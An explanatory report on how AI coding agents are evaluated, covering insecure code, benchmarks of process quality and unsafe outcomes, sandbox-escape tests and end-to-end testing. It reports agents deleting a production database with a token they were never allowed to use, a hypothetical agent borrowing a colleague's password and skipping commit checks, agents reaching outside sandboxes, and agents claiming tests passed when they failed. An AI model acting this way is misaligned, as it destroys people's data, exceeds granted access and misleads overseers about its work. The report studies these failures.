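Agents also copy flaws from the project they are working in. Sun and colleagues gave agents 20 programming tasks in C and C++ projects. They prepared two versions of each project, with the same task in both. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and contained a flaw in the other.

GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions passed 91.0% of the time in the secure projects and 42.0% in the flawed ones. The average drop for five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 points. The code only had to compile and withstand one known attack to pass, so these are not joint success rates like those above. In a second experiment, agents built web services next to unrelated ones they didn't need to read. The gap between secure and insecure neighbours averaged only 7.8 points.

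The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

### Planning and testing for attacks

Kimi-K3 tested one of its solutions in the Last Secure Code Benchmark thoroughly, but only for ordinary faults. The task was to rebuild a Java service that imports settings from an archive. Kimi-K3 wrote 27 checks, fixed a fault that made corrupt archives appear to import successfully, and added six more checks. None of the 33 checks used a malicious archive. The code read the settings with a function that creates any Java object named in the file, so an attacker could use a settings file to write other files on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same function.

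*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both had written functionally correct code. It checked each trajectory for signs that the agent had planned for the task's hidden security requirement, written code to meet it, or tested for it. Qwen, the less secure model, was less than half as likely to plan and test for these requirements.

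The same behaviours also helped to separate GPT-5.6 Sol's own secure solutions from its insecure ones. Across 166 working solutions, the correlation with passing the security tests was 0.29 for planning, 0.47 for writing a protection and 0.20 for testing. The correlation for writing a protection is unsurprising, since code that contains the right protection should pass a test for it. Security work in general did not help, and when Wang and colleagues counted every kind of security test, including those aimed at other weaknesses, the correlation for testing became slightly negative (−0.19).

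These are only correlations, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself labelled the trajectories. Training gives better evidence about cause. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on 1,648 examples, including 95 exercises in identifying security risks and 110 in writing security tests. They trained another copy on a similar number of coding examples without those exercises. On a set of web-service tasks, the joint success rate was 18.5% before training, 24.1% with coding examples alone and 32.2% with the security exercises included. On a second set, which involved features in existing projects, the copy trained with the exercises scored 12.7% and the other copy 10.0%, both below the untrained model's 13.3%.

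A further round of training brought larger gains. One version rewarded the model for passing functional and security tests. The other trained the model, without hints, to imitate a copy of itself that had detailed security hints. On BaxBench, a separate benchmark of web services, the best joint success rate was 6.9 points above the original model's. On 78 SusVibes tasks with types of weakness absent from the training data, the joint rate rose from 7.7% to 19.2%. Part of that gain came from writing more code that worked, and part from a rise in the share of working solutions that were secure, from 37.5% to 50%. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified also improved by up to 4.1 points, so the security training did not weaken its ordinary bug fixing.

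Hints that named the type of weakness barely improved security, while hints that gave the model concrete attack inputs and the safe response to them helped much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the hard part for the model is working out how a known type of attack would apply to the code it is writing.

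## Can a correct patch come from unsafe actions?

The vulnerabilities in the last section were all in finished code, where a reviewer could find them by reading the patch. But an agent can write secure, well-organised code and still do damage while producing it. It may delete a database, use someone else's password, skip a required check or change something unrelated to the task.

### Two runs with the same patch

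Suppose the online shop asks for a repair to `cancel_order`, and two agents return the same corrected function. The first agent creates a temporary database and runs the test there. The second can't connect to the team's shared test database, so it looks around and finds an administrator's password in a colleague's settings file. It logs in, empties the orders table to get a clean start, and runs the test. Then it saves its work with `git commit --no-verify`, which skips the checks the project normally runs before each commit.

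If two agents produce the same patch, a test of the final files gives both the same result, however they produced it. Adding assertions about the code still can't distinguish the agents, although it does help prevent incorrect patches from passing.

The second agent's unsafe actions don't appear in the patch. The orders table is not one of the project's files, and only the database server's records would show the login. Skipping the checks made no difference to the files, because this code would have passed them. A change outside the task is easier to find when it is in the project's own files, because it appears in the patch, but a functional test will still pass if the change breaks nothing that the test checks.

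A test that ran against the emptied database might expose the damage by accident, but this cannot happen in SWE-bench because it runs its tests on fresh copies of the code.

### Sorting the actions by harm

Many badly conducted runs hurt nobody, so it helps to separate four types of action:

| Type of action | Example from the shop | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | Running the same failing test twelve times without changing anything | Lost time and money |
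| Fragile | Submitting a correct fix without running any test | The next fix made this way may be wrong |
| Outside the permitted scope | Logging in with a colleague's password | The agent uses access that nobody gave it |
| Irreversible | Emptying a table that has no backup | Nobody can restore the data |

One action can belong to several types. Emptying the shared table was outside the permitted scope and, without a backup, irreversible. Permanently deleting an old database is also irreversible, but it is permitted if a developer told the agent to do it. Reading a colleague's private files is outside the permitted scope even if it changes nothing.

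Whether a command is safe also depends on where it runs. Emptying a table is routine in a temporary database, but it can shut down a business in the production database, which real customers use.

### How an agent deleted a production database

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 and working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers test changes.

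PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side of the story. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, stored on the user's machine. PocketOS said it had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send Railway's programming interface a single request to delete a production storage volume.

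Railway carried out the request at once. A deletion made through its website would have waited 48 hours, giving the customer time to cancel, but the programming interface had no such delay. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data and added the same delay to the programming interface.

Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Abdelwahab writes that it judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make clear how much access each one gave. Railway has a stake in how people divide the blame, but its account and PocketOS's complaint agree on the main events. The token's excessive access and the missing delay made the damage possible, but the agent did not have permission to use the token just because it was on the disk.

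There would have been no reason for a test of the agent's staging work to check the production volume, so the test could have passed while the company's customers were locked out of their data. Backups do not always help as much as they did here. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July, and that backups restored only part of the data.

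### Lucky passes

Incidents like these do not show how often agents behave badly. Two unrelated 2026 projects, both called AgentLens, try to measure the quality of an agent's whole run. The first, published in May by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, mainly covers wasteful and fragile work.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, collected 2,614 runs of the coding agent OpenHands on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using eight models. They wanted to find "lucky passes", in which the agent passes the tests after a poor process, such as repeating failed attempts or never checking its work. To judge the process, they needed a reference for each task:

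1. Software labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before. Reading a test file counts as exploration before the first edit, but it may count as verification afterwards.
2. The software merges five passing runs of the same task into a branching diagram. Runs that start the same way share a path until they diverge, and each complete path is one known way to solve the task.
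3. It compares another run with the diagram and scores it from 0 to 100. The run loses points if it omits steps found in the known solutions, works in an unusual order or keeps going back over the same ground. A run never forms part of its own reference.

Only 47 tasks had enough passing runs to build a reference. They supplied 1,136 passing runs, and 122 of these (10.7%) scored below 47 and so counted as lucky. The rates for each model were:

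| Model | Tests passed | Lucky share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues describe the 122 lucky passes as correct patches reached through weak processes, but by their own breakdown only 66 of them, or 5.8% of all passing runs, appear to fit that description. In 42 of these the agent kept trying until something worked, in 19 it made a short fix and never checked it, and in 5 it explored far more than it needed to. Of the rest, 41 were false passes, in which the agent fixed only part of the problem and passed because the tests were incomplete, and 15 were valid solutions that took an unusual approach.

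The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. It comes from a different version of the score, where it best separated passing runs from failing ones. A slightly higher or lower cutoff would change the number of lucky passes.

A lucky pass suggests that the agent may be unreliable, but it does not show that the agent was unsafe. The score does not measure whether the agent had permission for its actions or caused damage. An agent that reruns a failing test twenty times in its own temporary folder harms nobody. Another agent could use a colleague's password without permission and still score well because it read, edited and tested the code in the recommended order.

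The two problems can still be connected. Sahoo and colleagues argue that agents that succeed by trial and error may behave unpredictably when their actions can't be undone. Trying twelve commands on a production database is dangerous, not merely slow like trying twelve versions of a function.

### Reviewing a whole session

The second *AgentLens* paper (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) comes from Explyt, a company that makes a coding agent. It gives each agent 16 realistic programming jobs. Another language model plays the user twice for each job, once as neutral and once as mildly rude, for a total of 32 sessions per agent. Language models then review each session for the final result, how well the agent followed instructions and used tools, avoidable mistakes, and how pleasant the agent was to work with.

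The benchmark also has ordinary automated checks. One fails a session if the agent changed any file outside an allowed set. This simple test of permitted scope does not cover databases or other systems.

Reviewers can catch a misleading report that a test of the code would miss. They flagged seven of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 32 sessions for unreliable checking or reporting. In some of these, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although the record showed that some of the project's build checks had failed.

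Across 15 systems, the scores for the automated checks and for tool use had a correlation of only 0.40. This suggests that an agent's results may not reveal much about how well it uses its tools, but 15 systems are too few to be confident. Podivilov and colleagues also haven't formally tested whether their model reviewers agree with people. Their impression from small internal trials was that a model agreed with human reviewers at least as well as the humans agreed with each other.

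### Measuring unsafe outcomes

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It runs each task in a temporary container, a small isolated Linux system with its own files, emails, bank accounts or other material. Besides the agent's commands and replies, the container can record which processes each command starts, which files it reads or changes, and which network connections it opens. If an agent deletes a folder and then reports that it only tidied up, the record shows the deletion.

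Most of the 496 tasks involve an attack, such as an instruction hidden in an email. In the other 55, which are more relevant here, an ordinary request is ambiguous or incomplete, and the obvious shortcut is unsafe. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear out old records without saying which ones count as old. A careful agent would look at the records first, then limit the deletion or ask the user.

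A language model reads the full record and scores the outcome from 0 for serious harm to 1 for no harm. Li and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or less as unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe outcome on 20.0% of the 55 tasks, GLM-5 on 29.1% and GPT-5.4 on 30.9%. GLM-4.7-Flash was the worst of the twelve models at 61.8%, and the average was about 41%.

These percentages do not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers built every task around a tempting mistake. The tasks involve emails, calendars and social media as well as files, databases and system administration. With 55 tasks, the margin of error is more than 10 percentage points either way, so Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GLM-5 could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the runs and may have been lenient towards its own.

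Li and colleagues did not score whether the agents completed these 55 requests, so the results do not show how many successful runs were unsafe. A team relying on passing tests would need that figure.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of unsafe outcomes here but one of the highest rates of lucky passes, many of them short fixes that it never checked. The two rates come from different tasks, but this is another reason not to treat a lucky pass as a sign of danger.

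### Attempts and completed violations

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) defines the unsafe action rate as the share of runs in which the agent carried out at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. The rate excludes harmful actions that the agent attempted but a safeguard blocked before they ran.

This rate therefore measures the agent together with its safeguards. Adding a guard that checked each action before it ran lowered the rate by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, but the agent may have been just as likely to attempt to break the rules as before.

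The study examined skills, which are reusable written instructions for a kind of work, such as uploading files or completing a purchase. The researchers gave five small models skills that contained nothing harmful. The skills raised the success rate on ordinary tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and raised the unsafe action rate on harmful requests by the same amount. In one case, a user asked an agent in a simulated home to microwave a mobile phone. The agent refused when it had no skills, but with them it recognised the danger and turned the microwave on anyway.

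Zhang and colleagues also compared runs of the same harmful requests with and without skills. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent broke a safety rule but never achieved the harmful goal, so a check of the final result would have missed the violation. The counts match the rates for one model, Qwen3-30B, so they may not hold for the other four.

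These findings show that a harmless-looking result is weak evidence of harmless actions, even when the result is not a patch. They don't show how often coding agents break rules on legitimate tasks, because the users asked for something harmful.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

The models in those studies are mostly small or several versions old. The best figures for current models come from developers' own tests. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's evaluation, which gives a model a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks the model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox and puts something useful for the task outside it.

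Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely to escape sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests. Most real sandboxes don't have a deliberate weakness and a reward just outside, so Siren's rates are probably higher than those in ordinary work.

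Anthropic's monitoring gives a much lower figure. In a report that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and describes them as attempts to finish the user's task. A completion is usually one model response, and an agent may need hundreds for a single job. If a job takes 200 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of an unwanted action, about 2% of jobs will include one (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). The true share could be well below that, since 0.01% is an upper limit and the actions may cluster in a few jobs, but it could also be higher, since monitoring can miss actions.

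### Sound methods that look wrong

Programmers object, with some reason, that judging an agent's process penalises good work done in an unusual way. An experienced developer may recognise a bug at once and fix it without reading the files that others would read first. An agent that did the same could lose points because its run differed from other runs.

The 15 valid but unusual solutions among the lucky passes are examples of this. Without them, the rate would fall from 10.7% to 9.4%. Sahoo and colleagues reduce the problem by merging several runs instead of relying on one, and by giving credit to orderly runs even if they visit different files. But a method that none of the five reference runs used can still look like a mistake. In a trial on one task, the scores changed with the choice of reference runs, and sometimes with the order in which the software merged them.

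The objection is much weaker against rules that prohibit harmful actions. A rule against using other people's passwords still lets the agent solve the problem any other way, and a team can enforce that rule without deciding what a normal run looks like.

Scope rules can still be too strict. If a bug's cause is in a file the team left off the allowed list, an agent that fixes it there will fail Explyt's check even though the fix is correct. The agent should ask before it edits the file, but whoever reviews the run should also consider whether the list was wrong.

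### Judges and the blame for a failure

A team that finds a problem in a long record will also want to know which step caused it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether language models can identify that step, using runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a bug report.

The judge, GPT-5.5, received the same instructions each time, and the only change was whether it could see what happened after the step it was assessing. When it could, it blamed a later step than it did without that information in 59 of 70 runs, and the same step in 10. On average, the blame moved by 54% of the length of the run, or about 11 steps in a run of 20. Two other judge models showed the same shift on a set of 23 runs.

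The events were the same in both versions, so the judge's choice depended partly on the information it had about what happened afterwards. With the full record, it chose a step that opened or revealed one of the right files 90% of the time, although such steps made up only 41% of all steps. He and colleagues conclude that these judges identify steps relevant to the task, which may not be the steps that changed the result.

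The researchers tried to find out which steps were really responsible by restarting runs from 190 points and letting the agent continue eight times from each. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no single step had an effect that stood out from chance. The experiment therefore shows that the judges are biased, but not how often they blame the wrong step. Finding files is also simpler than editing code, so the bias may be different when an agent edits code.

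This bias matters less for detecting a forbidden action than for explaining a failure. A record containing a request to delete a production volume proves that the agent sent it, whatever a judge thinks of the earlier steps. But in a case like PocketOS's, a judge with the full record might blame only that request and overlook that the agent had earlier picked up a token it had no permission to use.

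## Why do users hit failures that component tests miss?

When a customer of the online shop clicks a button, she sets off a chain of steps in several programs. A mismatch between any two steps can stop the chain, even if a developer has tested each step separately.

### The chain behind one click

When a customer clicks "Cancel order", five things have to happen:

1. A script on the page responds to the click.
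2. The browser sends the server a request with the order number and a login cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the customer.
3. The server reads the request, works out who sent it and looks up its settings, such as the address of the payment company.
4. The server saves the order's new status in the database.
5. The server sends a reply, and the page shows the order as cancelled.

In the original cancel button, the mismatch between `orderId` and `order_id` broke the chain between steps 2 and 3. These constructed examples break it elsewhere:

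| Fault | Test that still passes | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The script looks for a button named `cancel`, but the page names it `cancel-order` | The page contains a button labelled "Cancel order" | Nothing happens |
| The shop has moved its server to another web address, and by default the script's requests don't carry the login cookie there | The test calls the function with the number of a logged-in customer | A request to log in, although she already has |
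| The code reads the payment company's address from a setting that exists only on the developer's computer | A mock replaces the payment company | An error message |
| The code saves the time of the cancellation, but the file that adds this column to the live database is missing | The test creates a new database that has the column | An error message, perhaps after the refund has gone through |
| The server's reply has a field named `status`, but the page looks for `state` | The server's function returns the right status | The order still looks paid, so she clicks again |

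Each test passes because it supplies its own version of whatever the component connects to. The test database has the new column because the test built it from the agent's latest code, and the mock payment company needs no address. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would also supply matching parts.

Some failures produce no error message, so the user doesn't know that anything went wrong. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren et al., 2026) describes a generated website whose form showed a success notice but stored nothing, because the site had no server or database. The paper's benchmark therefore checks the database log while a browser agent, a language model that clicks through the site as a person would, carries out each test. A test passes only if the log shows the right changes.

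Lu and colleagues' own coding system, running on a large Qwen3-Coder model, passed 64.7% of these browser tests, 77.8% of the tests that sent requests straight to the server, and 77.9% of the database tests. The three sets contain different test cases, so the browser tests may be harder, but one would also expect this gap if the parts work more often than the whole chain.

### A production site with 1,553 passing tests

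The same thing happened on a real home-rental website. Bilal and Mughal (2026) report in *All Green, Still Broken* that its test suite grew to 1,553 cases in six weeks and had to pass before every release. Six faults still reached users, including a repeat of one the developers had already fixed.

In one case, the page did not update when a user pasted a link to a listing into the search box. The server replied with an ordinary redirect, but the script on the page required a special header. The tests checked the server's reply without running a browser, so they could not detect the mismatch. In another, the buttons for choosing a budget did nothing. Each part worked on its own, and no test clicked the buttons.

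The site also served two countries. Users in the second could not save a search because a validation rule written for the first rejected a value that was valid in the second. The developers always tried out the site with an account in the first country.

Bilal and Mughal sorted all 252 of the project's bug-fix commits by where the fault lay. They placed 110 of them, or 44%, at boundaries that tests of single components cannot observe:

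- 35 involved the connections between parts in a user flow.
- 29 appeared only in a running browser.
- 23 affected only the second country.
- 23 came from a change in one part that upset a rule for the whole system.

The developers who wrote the study describe 44% as a lower bound, because the program that sorted commits by keywords in their messages counted any fix without the right keywords as ordinary server logic. But the figure could also be too high, since a message that mentions the browser may describe a fault that a component test would have caught. The 252 fixes also include many faults that no user ever saw, so 44% is not the share of user-facing failures. The study covers only the developers' own application, and they do not say whether AI generated any of the code.

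The repeated fault shows why it matters where a test runs. A misplaced quotation mark stopped one step of a form from loading, and the failure was visible only in a browser. The project's tests still ran without a browser after the first fix, so they passed when the same mistake came back.

### Eight kinds of structural failure

A broken connection often leaves evidence in the project's files, where a program can find it without running anything. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, define eight kinds of failure in which each piece of code looks valid but does not fit the rest of the repository. They searched for them in code from a controlled experiment and in 43 real repositories written largely with AI:

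| Kind of failure | Example | Found in 336 generated solutions | Found in 43 real repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing resource or result | Code opens a file that does not exist, or a function sometimes fails to return a value | 29 | 270 |
| Mismatch between files | One file supplies `user_name` and another reads `username` | 18 | 5 |
| Missing configuration | Code reads a setting that no file declares | 12 | 148 |
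| Missing package | Code imports a package that the project doesn't list, or that doesn't exist at all | 3 | 474 |
| Wrong internal call | Code calls a function in a way that its definition does not allow | 3 | 177 |
| Unresolved name | Code refers to a name that exists nowhere in the project | 2 | 62 |
| Faulty control flow | A loop never ends, or code can never run | 0 | 16 |
| Missing security check | A web address lacks the login check that similar addresses have | 0 | 0 |

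Their program represents the repository as eight graphs, which cover imports, function calls, packages, data formats, settings, files, web addresses and the possible order of execution. It then looks for a connection that one graph requires and another lacks. To find undeclared settings, for example, it works as follows:

1. It lists every place where the code would crash if a setting were missing.
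2. It removes the places where the code has a default value or handles the error.
3. It looks for each remaining setting in the project's configuration files.
4. It reports any setting that it can't find.

This method is meant to find faults like the undeclared setting and the mismatched reply, two of the five in the cancel-order table. The lost login cookie would be much harder to find this way because it depends on how the browser treats the two web addresses.

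The search for missing security checks can also overlook omissions. The program groups similar web addresses and flags one that lacks a check if at least 90% of its group have it. With nine addresses and one exception, the share is 8/9, or 89%, so only groups of ten or more can produce a warning. Mothukuri and Parizi suggest another reason for the zeros, which is that many of the real projects apply one login check to the whole application. The zeros are therefore not evidence that generated code rarely omits such checks.

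### How much the 65 missed failures show

In the controlled experiment, Mothukuri and Parizi tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on 60 tasks from ten established open-source projects. They varied how much of the project the model could see. Of the 336 solutions, 42 contained at least one failure, for a total of 67 failures.

Ordinary checks missed 65 of the 67. Type checkers, which verify that code passes the right kinds of data around, caught two. Test execution, security scanners and simple text searches caught none.

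The result for test execution needs particular caution. Mothukuri and Parizi examined the code before building an environment for it to run in, so the tests may have had little chance to exercise it. They acknowledge that installing the packages, as any normal build does, could have exposed up to three of the failures. They also designed their program to find faults that existing tools overlook, so the study's design partly explains the high share of missed failures.

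Some of the 67 may be false alarms. Mothukuri and Parizi checked all 20 findings in the four smaller categories by hand and confirmed every one. The other 47 fall into the two largest categories, missing resources and mismatches between files. For these, they refined the program by removing patterns of false alarms as they found them, but nobody independently audited its precision. If half of the 47 were wrong, about 44 failures would remain.

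The failures were most common in tasks that cut across several parts of a project, with about 45 failures per 100 solutions, compared with 16 for tasks in a single file and 13 for tasks in a few files. The paper presents these figures as the share of solutions affected, but they give the total of 67 only if they count failures. The pattern fits the idea of a chain, since a task that involves settings, web addresses and data formats has more connections to get wrong.

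The models also made different mistakes. GPT-4o produced all 18 mismatches between files, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 22 of the 29 missing resources. Newer models may well have different weaknesses, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often they make these mistakes.

### Failures in real repositories

The program found 1,152 failures across 35 of the 43 real repositories. That is far more per repository than in the experiment, perhaps because people often build such projects with little supervision, but these are also whole projects rather than single tasks. The study did not compare them with projects written by people.

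The largest category, missing packages, may wrongly include packages that are listed for installation. The program assumes that a Python package has the same name in the code as in the installation list, but some packages have different names. For example, code imports PyYAML as `yaml`. Mothukuri and Parizi mention this limitation but do not report how many of the 474 findings it affects.

An undeclared setting can be a false alarm too. In one of the repositories, a Next.js application with 72 files, the code read four settings that no file declared, including a secret key for its database service. Type checkers and security scanners found nothing wrong. But developers often keep secret keys out of a public repository and enter them on the hosting company's website. The program that flagged the four settings can't check values stored there, so its finding does not prove that the live application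 was broken.

### Screens that look finished

Testing whether an application works requires running it and using its controls. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 coding systems the designs for ten web and eight Android applications. People had marked where each control belonged and what it should do. An automated tester then looked for each control in the finished application and tried to use it.

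Thirteen of the 14 systems were better at putting controls in the right place than at making them work. On the web applications, the average score was 0.642 for position and 0.543 for behaviour, where 1 is perfect. The best combined score was 0.553 on the web applications, for Grok 4.6, and 0.378 on Android, for GPT-6 Astra.

In a check of 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did not respond. A low failure rate per control could produce this figure, because the designs average 325 controls per application. If 230 of them count towards the score and each has a 1% chance of failing, about 90% of applications will have at least one failure (1 − 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.90). Some of the controls marked unresponsive may also have worked, since the automated tester's results matched people's judgements in only 88% of a small set of cases. The behaviour scores are better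 evidence of a real weakness because they cover all the scored controls.

Some Android applications failed before anyone could use them. In 2.9% of the cases where Guo and colleagues tested the server, the agent supplied an empty folder in place of the file that sets up the database. Other applications inserted data that did not match the database's columns. A screenshot of the finished pages would not have revealed either fault.

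The agents' reports were not always reliable either. In 8.3% of runs, a check failed and the agent claimed it had passed. While building a job board, one agent wrote a script to test the application, but the script stopped because a program it needed was not installed. The agent's closing message still reported that the login and the pages had passed their checks. A false report like this is a fault in the agent's conduct and a sign that the application may be broken.

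### How Vibe Code Bench tests complete applications

SWE-Lancer (2025), an early benchmark that used end-to-end tests, gave models real freelance programming jobs worth $1 million in total. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) points out that these jobs were limited changes, not complete applications. It asks a model to build a whole web application from a short description in everyday language.

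It has 100 descriptions, half of them reserved for the published scores. The applications described range from a personal habit tracker to a company's system for approving purchases. Each description has 6 to 23 written user flows, for a total of 964 flows and 10,131 steps. In a social media application, for example, one flow is to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out.

The test runs like this:

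1. The model gets up to five hours, a command line, a browser, and services for storing data, sending email and taking test payments.
2. It submits an application that must start with one standard command. If the application doesn't start, it fails every flow.
3. A browser agent opens the application and follows each flow in a fresh browser session.
4. A flow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The application's score is the share of its flows that pass.

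Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, first considered unit tests. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) explains that nobody can write unit tests in advance for a program whose structure and function names the model has yet to choose. Vals AI could have specified those names in the descriptions, but the descriptions would then no longer have resembled a request from an ordinary user. A browser agent needs only the visible page, so it can test any design.

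The grading agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with human testers on 86.4% of steps. The human testers agreed with each other on 89% to 94%. An agent running on GPT-5.2 agreed with the human testers on only 36%, so the choice of grading agent can greatly change a score.

### Scores and common failures

Tran and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest at 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.6% and GPT-5.2 at 53.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored lowest at 1.2%.

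These differences between models were much larger on Vibe Code Bench than on SWE-bench, where models repair existing projects. Claude Opus 4.6 led MiniMax M2.5 by 42.7 points on Vibe Code Bench but by only 2.8 on SWE-bench. When a model fixes a bug in an existing project, the page, the server and the database already have working connections, but a model starting from scratch has to make them all.

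The average score can be high even when few applications work completely. Across the five best models, only 8.8% of applications passed every flow, and 12.8% passed none. Scores also fell when an application depended on outside services. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.3% on applications that needed neither email nor payments and 29.6% on those that needed both, although only seven applications did.

Tran and colleagues classified the failed flows in applications that did start:

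| Reason for the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| A feature was missing | 46.7% |
| Signing up, logging in or getting the right user role did not work | 20.4% |
| The application refused something it should have allowed | 14.8% |
| The page did not display or navigate properly | 6.0% |
| The application stored or processed data wrongly | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

Nearly half of the failures were therefore missing features, not broken connections between working parts. The login failures and wrongful refusals, which make up more than a third, better illustrate what component tests miss. The most common type of wrongful refusal came from mistakes in the database rules for which users may read or change each row. A test that connects to the database with an administrator's key bypasses those rules, so it can pass while every ordinary user gets an error.

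The low share for data errors may be an undercount, because the browser agent would miss a wrong value that no page displays. The agent also does not check whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) describes a common configuration problem. The page needs the server's address, which build tools write into the page's files. Weaker models often supplied the address only when the application started, after those files had been built. Both the page and the server could be correct, but the page could not reach the server.

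Across the 16 models, those that used the browser more while they worked, mostly to try out their own applications, tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). This does not prove that testing caused the higher scores, because better models may be more inclined to test their work. But GPT-5.2 used the browser nearly three times as often as the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex and scored 53.5%, compared with 37.9% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

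### The newest results

Scores have risen quickly since then. These were the leading models on 3 December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6% |

Smaller models have improved too. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.4% in Tran and colleagues' tests, and Claude Haiku 5.5 now scores 76.6%.

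Vals AI changed its grading between the old and new scores. Since November, a flow has passed only if every step succeeds, and a second model has reviewed each failure to check that the application was at fault, not the browser agent. Vals AI also removed or corrected steps that were unclear or impossible. All scores fell when it regraded existing applications under the new rules, so the rise from 61.8% to 83.5% probably understates the improvement.

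The order of the leading models is less certain. With 50 applications, the best models' scores in the earlier tests had standard errors of four to five points, larger than the gaps between most models in the table.

Even at 83.5%, about one flow in six contains a step that fails. An average flow has about ten steps, so if each step worked 98.2% of the time and failures were independent, 83.4% of flows would succeed (0.982¹⁰ ≈ 0.834). Real failures tend to cluster, because a broken login breaks every flow that needs it, but the calculation shows how a 1.8% failure rate per step can leave users with many broken tasks.

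Models may have more trouble extending an application if they also wrote the original. *vibench*, a separate benchmark, tested nine models on building applications from scratch and on extending existing ones. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct result on the first try in 46% of cases. Extending a stable reference application was easier than starting from scratch, but seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own code, because earlier errors made new ones more likely.

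### An app with 154 tests and none for posting

When an agent builds an application, it often writes the tests too. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), a comparison of Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, found that the generated tests were the most troublesome part of the applications and often failed to cover required functions, especially more complex ones.

Christopher Meiklejohn, a programmer, had this problem with a social app he built with Claude Code. Users of the app look up an album, write about it and post the result to a shared feed. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, March 2026) reports that Claude had written 154 tests, which covered features such as tournaments, badges and comments, but none of them wrote and submitted a post.

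These were end-to-end tests, but none of them submitted the page's form for creating a post. Eleven were in a file named after posts, but they checked only that certain pages appeared. Other tests needed an existing post, for example to try out the "like" button, and they created it by sending a request directly to the server. If the form had sent a wrong field name, as the shop's cancel button did, all 154 tests could still have passed.

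Meiklejohn had told Claude in the project's instructions to write a test for every new behaviour that users would see. Claude then wrote 113 more tests, nearly all for features it was adding at the time. Posting was already several weeks old, so an agent could follow the instruction and never test posting. He doesn't report that posting ever broke, so the missing tests are evidence only of a risk to users.

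A different failure did reach users after Meiklejohn, who no longer trusted the tests, asked Claude to measure how much of the server's code they ran. The tests ran 42% of the code that handles requests. But Claude had put part of the measuring code into the live server, where it worked only in a special build. The ordinary build crashed on startup and took the site down. None of the tests had started the ordinary build.

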